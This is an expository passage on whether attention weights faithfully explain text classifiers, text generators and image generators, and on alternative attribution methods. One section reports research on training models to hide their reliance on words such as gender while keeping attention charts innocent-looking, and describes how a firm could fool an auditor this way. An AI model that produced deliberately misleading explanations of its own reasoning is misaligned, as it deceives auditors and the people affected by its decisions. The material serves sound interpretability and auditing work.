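Their first objection is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, so a researcher can't treat the weights as separate parts to swap. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text. They found weights that highlight "was", but did not find a trained model that would produce them.

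Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, and that finding another does not make the first false. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, so many combinations of attention weights will lead to the same result.

The argument about exclusivity is reasonable when a text contains several sufficient reasons. If a filter classifies the retailer's email as advertising, "20% off" and "until Sunday" might each be enough, and a chart that highlights either one would be informative. But "was" is no reason to call a film bad, so the argument does not justify a chart that highlights it. For that example, the reply depends on the objection that no ordinary model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this objection on six of the original tasks, using the same kind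 of BiLSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained a version that gave every position the same weight and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses positive cases or raises false alarms. F1 dropped from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on another news dataset. They dropped both news tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". 20 Newsgroups had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments, so some of Jain and Wallace's most striking numbers came from a model that barely needed attention, though their moderate correlations on the other tasks still stand.

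Next they trained the model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. On the film sentences, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. But if a new random start is enough to highlight different words, the weights for such a patient partly reflect chance, so they are still hard to interpret.

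### What the learned weights are good for

Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test asks whether attention weights are useful to a different model. They built a small diagnostic network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and then combines the words according to weights that someone else has set. If the BiLSTM's attention had picked out relevant words, its weights should help this network to classify the texts. The table gives the network's F1 with weights from four sources:

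| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat equal weights on every task, and they also beat the weights that the small network learned. The gain is very large for diabetes and very small for the film sentences. Arbitrary weights could not have produced these gains, so the BiLSTM's attention contains information about which words are relevant to the task.

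The diagnostic test gives better evidence that attention finds relevant words than that it faithfully explains the BiLSTM. A word can help the small network predict diabetes even if the BiLSTM's own prediction does not depend on it.

The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first while using different attention. During training, this adversary minimised the following quantity for each text:

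$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

For a yes-or-no question, TVD is the gap between the probabilities $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ that the adversary and the original model assign to "yes". KL measures how far the adversary's attention weights $\alpha_a$ are from the original weights $\alpha_b$. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors changing the attention weights over keeping the predictions similar. The adversary must compute its weights for all texts with one set of parameters, so it is much more constrained than a separate search for each text.

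On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary that classified about as well as the original model with clearly different attention weights. The average distance between the two sets of weights was between 0.41 and 0.51, on a scale that ends at about 0.69. So a trained model can reach the same predictions with different attention, as Jain and Wallace had proposed. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that the text-by-text search had made this look considerably easier than it is. In a positive review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the attention on a single unrelated word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

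For the diagnostic network, they used adversaries whose weights were even further from the original. On both film tasks, the network performed worse with those weights than with equal weights, which suggests that the adversaries had shifted weight away from the useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations. The diabetes result is less clear, since the network performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with the BiLSTM's, but still better than with equal weights.

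The anemia result does not fit this pattern, because the adversary's weights were rather different from the original weights but equally useful, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most cases in this dataset are positive and that a few words usually indicate the diagnosis, which makes the original attention hard to replace. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original, at a distance of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks, but this difference is small on a scale that ends at 0.69. A simpler reason for the similar scores may be that equal weights already reached 0.873, which left the test little room to separate good weights from bad ones.

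Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the adversary experiment and judged that it shows little. An adversary trained to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the text and so towards similar attention. This may partly explain why the adversary failed to find very different weights. They add that a large distance between two sets of weights does not show whether the new set is misleading or just another good explanation. Deciding that would require knowing which words in each text are relevant, and most of these datasets lack that information.

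### Attention that hides a word

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversary to distribute its attention differently from another model. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give little attention to specific words while continuing to use them, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises attention on those words. They report that accuracy fell surprisingly little across several models and tasks. Their published code covers text generation as well as classification, which is unusual in this dispute.

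Mixing makes such hiding possible. If the hidden state of a neighbouring word already contains the gender, the model can attend to that word and give the gender word itself a weight near zero. In the retailer's case, a supplier could train a model that uses "34" to write to Ana but puts almost no attention on it. Someone reading the chart could then conclude that her age had played no part.

Pruthi and colleagues tested this on people by showing them predictions from a model that was biased against gender minorities, together with attention charts. Some charts showed ordinary attention, some came from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and some came from the group's new training method. The manipulated charts led people to think that the model did not rely on gender. The group reports that people found the charts from its own method more believable than those from the adversary.

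This is a stronger challenge than the one from Jain and Wallace because the trained model itself produces the misleading weights. But someone has to train the model to produce them, so the result gives little evidence of how often ordinary training hides a word. The possibility still matters to an auditor, because a firm that wanted to conceal its use of gender could hand over genuine attention weights from the model it runs, and the auditor could not detect the problem from the chart.

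### Convincing charts without any intent to deceive

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, tried to improve attention as an explanation, but in one of two cases they made it more convincing without making it better. Their recurrent model classified how one named thing relates to another in sentences such as "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive". Human annotators had marked the words that express the relation, in this case "hurt", and Zhong and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the model for attending to those words.

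To check faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn and treated the one whose absence lowered the model's confidence most as the most influential. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to reach it. On a dataset about who or what benefits or harms whom, ordinary attention required checking 8.5 words on average when the model was right. Words ranked above the influential one received 78% of the attention on average, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random weights. With the extra training, a person needed to check only about 2 words, and 100 marked examples produced nearly all of that improvement.

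The same method failed on a second dataset, about opinions in news texts. People judged the new attention a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ordinary attention, and preferred it about twice as often. But a reader would have had to check 17 words to find the most influential one, and 69% of the attention lay on words ranked above it, which is again worse than chance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model learned to attend to words it did not need because the annotators had marked long phrases that included them.

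The check considers only a single word, and a model could rely on several together. Even so, the researchers were not trying to deceive anyone. They rewarded attention that matched human judgement, and human judges approved of it. A vendor that adjusts its attention charts in response to customer feedback could easily do the same.

### Attempts to make attention faithful

If mixing is the problem, keeping each hidden state closer to its own word should help. Tutek and Šnajder first measured the problem by calculating what the BiLSTM would predict if a single position received all the attention, for each position in turn. Only informative words should produce a confident prediction. In their example from a film review, nearly every word, including those that express no opinion, gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence. On a news task, the average probability over positions was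 0.89, although a neutral position should give about 0.5.

This also explains the review with "waste". After the BiLSTM has read the whole text, the hidden state at "was" may also contain the negative verdict, so it hardly matters which of the two words gets the attention.

Tutek and Šnajder tried several remedies. One penalises the model when a hidden state moves too far from the vector of its own word, and another makes the model fill in masked words while it learns to classify. With the penalty, F1 on the film sentences fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.5 out of 100, but the predictions became much more dependent on the attention weights. Shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 18 points instead of 5, and by 43 instead of 13 on the longer film reviews.

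That dependence is necessary for attention to explain anything, but it doesn't guarantee that the words with the highest weights are the most important. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof". In a preliminary experiment, they added layers to the ordinary BiLSTM. With three layers, shuffling the attention weights on the longer film reviews lowered performance by only 1.4 points, so the final weights had become almost irrelevant. This suggests that attention may explain deeper models poorly, although extra BiLSTM layers are different from transformer layers.

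Chrysostomou and Aletras gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on context. The model multiplies each hidden state by this score as well as by its attention weight. They tested the method on five kinds of classifier, including BERT, by removing the highest-ranked word from a text and counting how often the prediction changed. With the kind of attention that transformers use, the modification improved rankings based on attention weight multiplied by its gradient, raising the share of changed predictions from 8.2% to between 11.3% and 12.6%. Rankings based on attention weight alone became slightly less informative, with the share falling from 5.4% to between 4.3% and 4.8%.

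Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why researchers use attention as an explanation. They observe that papers on attention often don't say what the explanation is for. In many cases, the implied purpose is to show a developer which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction. Methods that calculate importance scores for the input were designed for this purpose, and Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use attention instead. They consider it a coincidence that attention also provides one number per token.

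Bastings and Filippova's position paper reports no new measurements, but its argument doesn't depend on attention being useless. Even if attention weights are somewhat informative, there is less reason to use them when a more direct method is available. The results from Serrano and Smith and from Chrysostomou and Aletras are consistent with this, because gradients improved the ranking in both. Importance scores still have to pass tests before anyone can rely on them. Bastings and Filippova's argument also doesn't rule out studying attention itself, for example to learn what a particular head does.

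### Tests where the right answer is known

Most of these experiments had to compare attention with another imperfect measure. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided this by inventing tasks in which they knew which part of the input mattered. Each input had nine segments, of which one determined the correct label and the other eight were background. The model had to find the relevant segment without being told which one it was.

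In two of their examples, ordinary training produced models with 100% accuracy whose attention favoured the relevant segment only about 67% of the time. One of these models had learned to find the relevant segment for two of the three labels. For the third, it tended to attend to the irrelevant background, but its final layer had learned that a background-like mixture means the third label, so it still answered correctly. A better solution existed, but training did not reach it.

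The tasks were tiny and artificial, and the examples show that such failures can happen but not how often. Pandey and colleagues also found that methods that concentrate attention on fewer segments improved the match.

They also examined one generative model, an older system that writes image captions word by word. They compared its attention for words such as "dog" with a human-drawn box around the dog, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The 20 image patches with the most attention scored 0.43, while 20 random patches scored 0.24. The model was trained without the boxes, so it had learned something about where objects are. However, a match with the box is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

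### Definitions and facts

Much of the argument over exclusivity is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights are a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model connects input and output. Jain and Wallace concede that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that is sufficient but not unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that some researchers only require an explanation to be plausible, and by that standard the alternative weights don't show that attention fails as an explanation. The retailer's marketing team might accept that standard when looking for ideas for the next subject line, but Ana could not accept it when answering a complaint.

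Researchers also disagree about how many wrong explanations are tolerable. Tutek and Šnajder cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that even a small share of misleading explanations makes the model's other explanations untrustworthy. They contrast her view with that of Zachary Lipton, one of Pruthi's co-authors, who would still trust a model that makes mistakes if people would make the same ones. Measuring the share of wrong explanations in an experiment would not settle how large a share is acceptable.

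The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that attention correlates only weakly or moderately with other importance measures in a BiLSTM, and that different weights can support the same prediction. The diagnostic network and the deletion tests also showed that the learned weights are not arbitrary. It is still unclear how often ordinary training leads to misleading attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that large departures from the usual weights are hard to reach on some tasks, while Zhong's and Pandey's groups found misplaced attention in models that nobody had manipulated. The answer seems to depend on the task and on how much the model mixes its inputs.

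Whether any of this applies to a model that writes subject lines is also a factual question, and the classifier experiments cannot settle it. Serrano and Smith warn that even their test would not transfer directly, since a generator chooses among thousands of tokens and almost any deletion might change its choice from "run" to "pair".

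## What attention shows in current text and image generators

Today's text generators are transformers with many attention heads in many layers, whereas most of the 2019 dispute concerned a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The effect of this difference isn't obvious. Attention could matter more in a transformer, because it is the only step that moves information from one token to another, but each weight could matter less, because the information can take so many routes.

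Researchers can test whether attention affects an output by changing the attention while the model runs, keeping the prompt and learned parameters fixed, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a chart suggests that the model wrote "run" because it attended to "running shoes", blocking attention to those words should make "run" less likely. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, argues that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of what causes an output, and that researchers need direct tests like this intervention.

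### Raising the attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested four text-generating models. They first measured how attention falls with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 places back gets about 92% less attention on average than one five places back. The model still uses earlier text, possibly because function words (articles, prepositions and, in this paper, punctuation) relay information across the gap. If so, more attention to function words should improve the model's predictions.

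The intervention adds a fixed number $\delta$ to the score of every function word before softmax, in all heads and layers. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adding 2 to the score of "running" would raise its weight from 0.1 to about 0.45. In the real models, the same addition raised attention to function words by only 16% to 24%, probably in part because function words are so common that many of them share the extra weight.

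| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 2 | No significant effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely reflects what the model does without driving it, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They verified the shift in attention at only one distance, five tokens, and give figures for only two of the four models. At distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of an effect matters most, an attention sink could have absorbed the change. In describing their method, they also don't define what the percentage points measure. All four models are small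 by current standards, none had been trained to follow instructions, and the experiments used only two seeds. The intervention treats all heads alike, so helpful and harmful changes may have cancelled out.

Function words do seem to matter in another way. When the researchers inserted commas at likely clause boundaries in texts for GPT-2, the probability of a target word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They infer that a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector at its position, which later tokens can use. But they inserted the content words at random places, so placement may explain some of the difference.

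Dangal and Shakya's own figures contradict one of their supporting arguments. In a memory test with four invented names, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials at a distance of 80 tokens, and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They present this as the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. But attention had declined less in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA (90%), so the model that kept more attention was also more accurate.

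### Attention to a forbidden word

Attention weights are never negative, so a chart can highlight "adventure" even when the brief forbids the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) examined whether attention shows when a model will ignore such a ban, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Rana compiled 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". Some came from databases of idioms and facts, and another language model generated many of the others. Rana told Qwen not to use the obvious word. The model used it anyway in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

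Among the prompts with the strongest pull, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. An attention chart averaged over heads would therefore look practically the same whether or not the model followed the instruction, although one might expect failures to show more attention to the forbidden word or less to "Do not".

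The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. Someone who looked only at the failures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that this attention pattern caused them. Rana's first version of the paper lacked the comparison with successes, and the corrected version added it.

Successes and failures did differ in how much each part of the model changed the forbidden word's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. In the last layer, attention lowered the logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward network raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. That attention lowered the logit in both cases cannot be seen from the attention weights alone.

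Rana also intervened on the model with activation patching. For 250 prompts, the study replaced the vector at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time, with the vector from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38, so the late layers had carried the ban's effect. Replacing only a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

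These results come from one model and one-word answers. The attention figures are averages over heads, so an individual head might still behave differently in failures. The retailer would probably learn more by comparing the probability of "adventure" with and without the ban. In Rana's experiment, the ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

### Finding out what a head does

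An attention head may give most of its weight to the subject of a sentence whenever it reaches a verb, but this doesn't show that the rest of the model uses what the head passes on. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) sets out a test for four GPT-2 heads of this kind. At the verb, the test restricts these heads' attention to either the subject or another noun in the sentence. If the heads matter, restricting them to the wrong noun should make the model continue as if that noun were the subject. The test also applies the same restriction to four randomly chosen heads, since disturbing any four heads might change the output.

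*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attention patterns can distinguish a model's correct generations from incorrect ones. This doesn't show that the patterns cause the errors, since they could be symptoms of a cause elsewhere. The paper therefore also switches off the most informative heads, again with randomly chosen heads as a comparison.

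These tests take much more work than reading a chart. They also answer a more general question than Ana's, because knowing that a head tracks subjects does not explain why her email mentions running.

### Attention as raw material for an importance score

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use interventions to learn which heads deserve trust, and then calculate importance scores from those heads' weights. Their method, AT2, divides the input into sources, which can be tokens or sentences, and works as follows:

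1. The model writes an answer to a prompt. The software then blocks a random half (on average) of the sources, by preventing every head from attending to them, and records how probable the same answer still is. It repeats this 32 times with different random choices.
2. For every head, the software adds up the attention weights on each source and averages them over the tokens of the answer.
3. It repeats both steps for 2,000 training examples and fits one coefficient per head, so that the resulting scores predict the effects of blocking as well as possible.
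4. For a new text, it needs only the attention weights and the fitted coefficients.

With $a_h(s)$ for the attention of head $h$ to source $s$ and $\theta_h$ for the head's coefficient, the importance score is:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

Suppose one attention head gives "running shoes" a weight of 0.3 and "Sunday" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average of the two heads ranks "Sunday" first, with 0.4 against 0.2. Weighting the heads by fitted coefficients of, say, 0.9 and 0.1 ranks "running shoes" first, with 0.28 against 0.16.

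Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news or answered questions from documents, and the third was a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They blocked the five sources with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of blocking random sets of sources. AT2 did better than averaged attention and a gradient method on all three models. It performed about as well as a method that must run the model at least 32 times for every new text.

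Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model generated the length of a player's shortest field goal from a football report. The average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted the words about the field goals.

This is good evidence that the attention weights of a modern generator contain usable information about what influenced a text. It also confirms that attention matters, because the fitting relies on how the output changes when the software blocks connections. But a reader of raw weights cannot tell which heads to rely on, and taking the plain average means assuming that all are equally informative.

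AT2 learns to predict the effect of blocking sources, and the test also blocks sources, so AT2's scores could be less accurate under another definition of importance. The coefficients also stay the same for every text, so AT2 cannot adjust when a head's attention to a word sometimes supports the output and sometimes opposes it, as it might with "adventure". Fitting takes roughly as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but after that a new explanation takes less than half the time of a single run.

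### How image generators link words to regions

The retailer might also want a picture for the email and prompt an image generator with "a red running shoe on a wet street". Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, refines a compressed version of the picture, which is a grid with a vector at each position.

The prompt enters through cross-attention, which follows the same formula as attention in a language model. Queries come from positions in the picture, and keys and value vectors come from the tokens of the prompt. Each position divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. One position might give 0.5 to "shoe", 0.3 to "red" and 0.2 to everything else, and receive a mixture of their value vectors in those proportions.

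To make a heat map for "shoe", software collects the weight that each position gives to that word and shades the picture accordingly. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, developed an early method for doing this across the whole generation process. There is one small map for each head, layer and step, often at different resolutions. DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up. With $F_{t,l,h}$ for the enlarged map of head $h$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, the value for word $k$ at the point $(x,y)$ is:

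$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,l,h}F_{t,l,h}[x,y,k]$$

To get an outline instead of gradual shading, DAAM keeps only the points that reach a set share of the map's maximum, such as 40%.

Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives were impractical. Calculating gradients for every pixel at every step would take too long, and in their pilot experiments even a small change to the input produced a very different picture, which makes it hard to attribute any difference to one word.

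### Testing heat maps against objects

The usual test compares a heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score, intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If the two areas are the same size and 80% of each lies inside the other, the score is about 67 out of 100. On images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from realistic captions, DAAM scored up to 64.8 for common objects, while marking the entire image scored 20.4.

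Actions and qualities have no clear outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the maps fitted such words. The typical rating was close to "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for adverbs and numerals. Their stated purpose was to demonstrate plausibility, which is the most these ratings can show.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) produces sharper maps for Flux, a newer generator in which text and image tokens attend to each other and every layer updates both. The user adds a list of concepts, such as "shoe", "street" and "sky". The concepts take in information from the image but send none back, so adding them doesn't change the image. The method builds its maps from the vectors that the attention step outputs, rather than from the attention weights. It takes the dot product of each image patch's output with each concept's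 output, applies softmax across the concepts, and averages the results over several layers.

The table compares the overlap scores on two collections of photographs:

| Method | Generator | One main object | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Raw cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The gain over raw cross-attention in the same generator suggests that the attention weights leave out much of what the model computes about a location. This fits the findings on value vectors in BERT.

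The researchers added noise to these photographs, none of which Flux had generated, and passed them through the model. The scores therefore measure how well Flux's internal vectors locate objects in an existing picture. The method also prevents the concepts from affecting the image. *BiasMap* (2025), which looks for social bias in generated pictures, also maps words that need not appear in the prompt. The retailer could map "luxury" on the shoe picture and might get a clear region, although nobody had asked for luxury.

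### Where an object is and why the model drew it

Attention maps become unreliable when an object mentioned in the prompt is missing from the picture. In an example from *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), the prompt mentioned a cat and a frog, but the generator drew only the cat. The map for "cat" was accurate, while the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. *Attend-and-Excite* calls such maps misleading and not viable as explanations.

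Attention maps can still help diagnose a problem. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra". When the two words' maps overlapped little, both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of the pictures, compared with 10% to 36% when the maps overlapped strongly. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) links this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the similarity of the vectors that represent the words. In Flux, *Diffusion Probe* (2026) finds that scattered maps in the early steps accompany missing or distorted objects, so software can predict a poor result before the picture is finished. A retailer who generates hundreds of product pictures could use such a warning without knowing whether attention causes the failures.

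*Attend-and-Excite* comes closer to a causal test of attention. During generation, it adjusts the unfinished picture so that neglected words get more attention. In the example with a cat and a frog, both animals then appear. But because the method changes the picture as well as the attention weights, it doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Tang and colleagues generated an image of "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" while forcing the model to reuse all the cross-attention weights from the original. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey or wooden. Heat maps of those weights would have been identical for all three images, so they could not explain why the sheds looked different. The new adjective affected the image through the value vectors, which the maps leave out.

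The map for "shoe" in the retailer's picture therefore shows where the model sent information from that word, and usually where the shoe is. It doesn't show that the word was necessary, because the generator might draw a shoe in the same place if the prompt mentioned only a runner's foot on a wet street. The only way to find out is to change the prompt or the model's calculation.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, changed Stable Diffusion's calculation one head at a time. As the model generated 2,100 pictures, they first recorded which of 34 concepts, such as material or animals, each of its 128 cross-attention heads matched most strongly. They used these records to rank the heads for each concept, then disrupted the heads in that order by multiplying their weights for the words of the prompt by −2.

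In one example, disrupting the 11 heads most relevant to material removed a copper object's copper look. Disrupting the least relevant heads first left the copper visible until 71 were disrupted. Automatic image-text comparisons showed the same tendency across several concepts. However, the disruption used negative weights, which softmax can never produce, so the heads were doing something they never do in normal use. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to altered weights that had a similar problem.

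A more practical experiment used the same rankings to correct mistakes. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the plant when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues rescaled the weights of each head according to its relevance to the intended and unintended concepts, and the share of misread words fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. Changing the heads and looking at the new pictures showed that individual heads can influence what an image generator draws, which a heat map of the original picture cannot show.

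## How feature-importance scores are computed

Bastings and Filippova recommended explaining a model's output with methods that score the input directly, rather than with attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts the dozens of such methods by the calculation they use. Gradient methods trace the model's calculation backwards from the output. Path methods add up gradients at many points between two inputs. Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Shapley methods average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

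"Additive" means that the importance scores should sum to the target score for the actual input minus the target score for a baseline, but several common methods satisfy this only in special cases.

### Gradients

Gradients estimate the effect of small changes, but a word such as "shoes" can't change by a small amount. The software therefore computes gradients for the word's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, because the numbers in it can change by any amount. It runs the model once on the brief and then works backwards through the calculation to get a gradient for every entry of every embedding.

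The plain gradient, which researchers call saliency, shows how sensitive the target score is to each entry. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a paper about a software library for such scores, describes it as a first-order approximation: near this one input, the method treats the model as a straight line and reads off the slopes. Gradient-times-input goes a step further and estimates how much each token contributed. With $x_{ij}$ for entry $j$ of token $i$'s embedding and $f$ for the target score:

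$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and the gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, its score is $0.6-0.1=0.5$. Unlike an attention weight, the score can be negative.

In a linear model, where the target score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the gradient is the weight, so gradient-times-input gives exactly what each input contributes. In a neural network, which is not linear, the method can be badly wrong where the target score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.993 at $x=1$. The whole rise is due to $x$, but the curve is almost flat at $x=1$, with a gradient of 0.034, so gradient-times-input gives $x$ a score of only 0.034. Something similar could happen with Ana's email. If the brief makes "run" almost certain, small changes to "running shoes" barely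 affect its probability, and the most important words could get scores near zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat spot by measuring the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves all input numbers from the baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$ in a straight line, and averages the gradients it meets:

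$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha=0$, the real input at $\alpha=1$, and the midpoint between them at $\alpha=0.5$. In text, $x_i$ is a single entry of a word's embedding. The word's score is the sum of the scores of all its entries, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes.

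The scores have the property of completeness, so they add up to the difference in target score between input and baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

On each tiny step along the line, the change in the target score is the sum of every input's gradient times the distance that input moved. An input's importance score is the sum of its own terms over all the steps, so the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in the target score.

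Software has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. For $1-e^{-5x}$, where the true value is 0.99, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.03 with one step, 0.87 with 20 and 0.97 with 100. The one-step version with a zero baseline is the same as gradient-times-input. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers studying the internal parts of models rediscovered this shortcut and named it attribution patching.

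Completeness also lets anyone check the calculation by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the two roughly match. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, the only generative model among their examples.

More steps don't always help. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts generator, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. As the embeddings move along the line, the model can switch subnetworks, and the target score can jump. The scores were then far from the true difference. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed substantially reduced the gap, but it also changes the calculation being explained.

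Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, need only one backward pass. They replace gradients with rules for passing the output back through each layer, which helps where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these rules make the scores depend on how a network is built. They construct two networks that give the same output for every input, yet each method scores the two networks differently. Integrated Gradients gives them identical scores because it uses only the gradients of the function they share.

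They also argued that only Integrated Gradients satisfies a short list of such properties, but other researchers found counterexamples to their claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of conditions. For each set, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a defined class that satisfies it. This makes the method less arbitrary, but it gives a user who doesn't need those properties no reason to prefer it.

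### Leave-one-out

Perturbation methods need no gradients, so they also work when the retailer can't see inside the model. Suppose the model sometimes opens a subject line with "Hurry", and the marketer wants to know whether "20% off" or "until Sunday" is responsible. The target score is the log-probability of "Hurry" as the opening, minus its log-probability when the brief contains neither phrase:

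| Phrases in the brief | Target score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "20% off" only | 1.0 |
| "until Sunday" only | 0.2 |
| Both | 2.0 |

A deadline alone gives the model little reason to write "Hurry", but a deadline on a discount does.

A feature's leave-one-out score is the drop from the complete input:

$$\text{score}_i=f(\text{all features})-f(\text{all features except } i)$$

For "20% off", this gives $2.0-0.2=1.8$, and for "until Sunday", $2.0-1.0=1.0$. The scores add up to 2.8, although the two phrases together raised the target score by only 2.0.

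The method needs one run with the complete brief and one with each feature removed, and each score is the exact effect of removing that feature. It can fail completely when the input repeats information. If the discount appears in both the brief and an attached product list, removing either mention may change nothing. Both mentions then score zero, even though the model would not have written "Hurry" without a discount.

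*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time from a mask embedding to its actual embedding, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. By the completeness argument, the word's score before rescaling must equal the change in target score from masking that word alone. This is the same as leave-one-out with a mask in place of the removed word.

### LIME's local line

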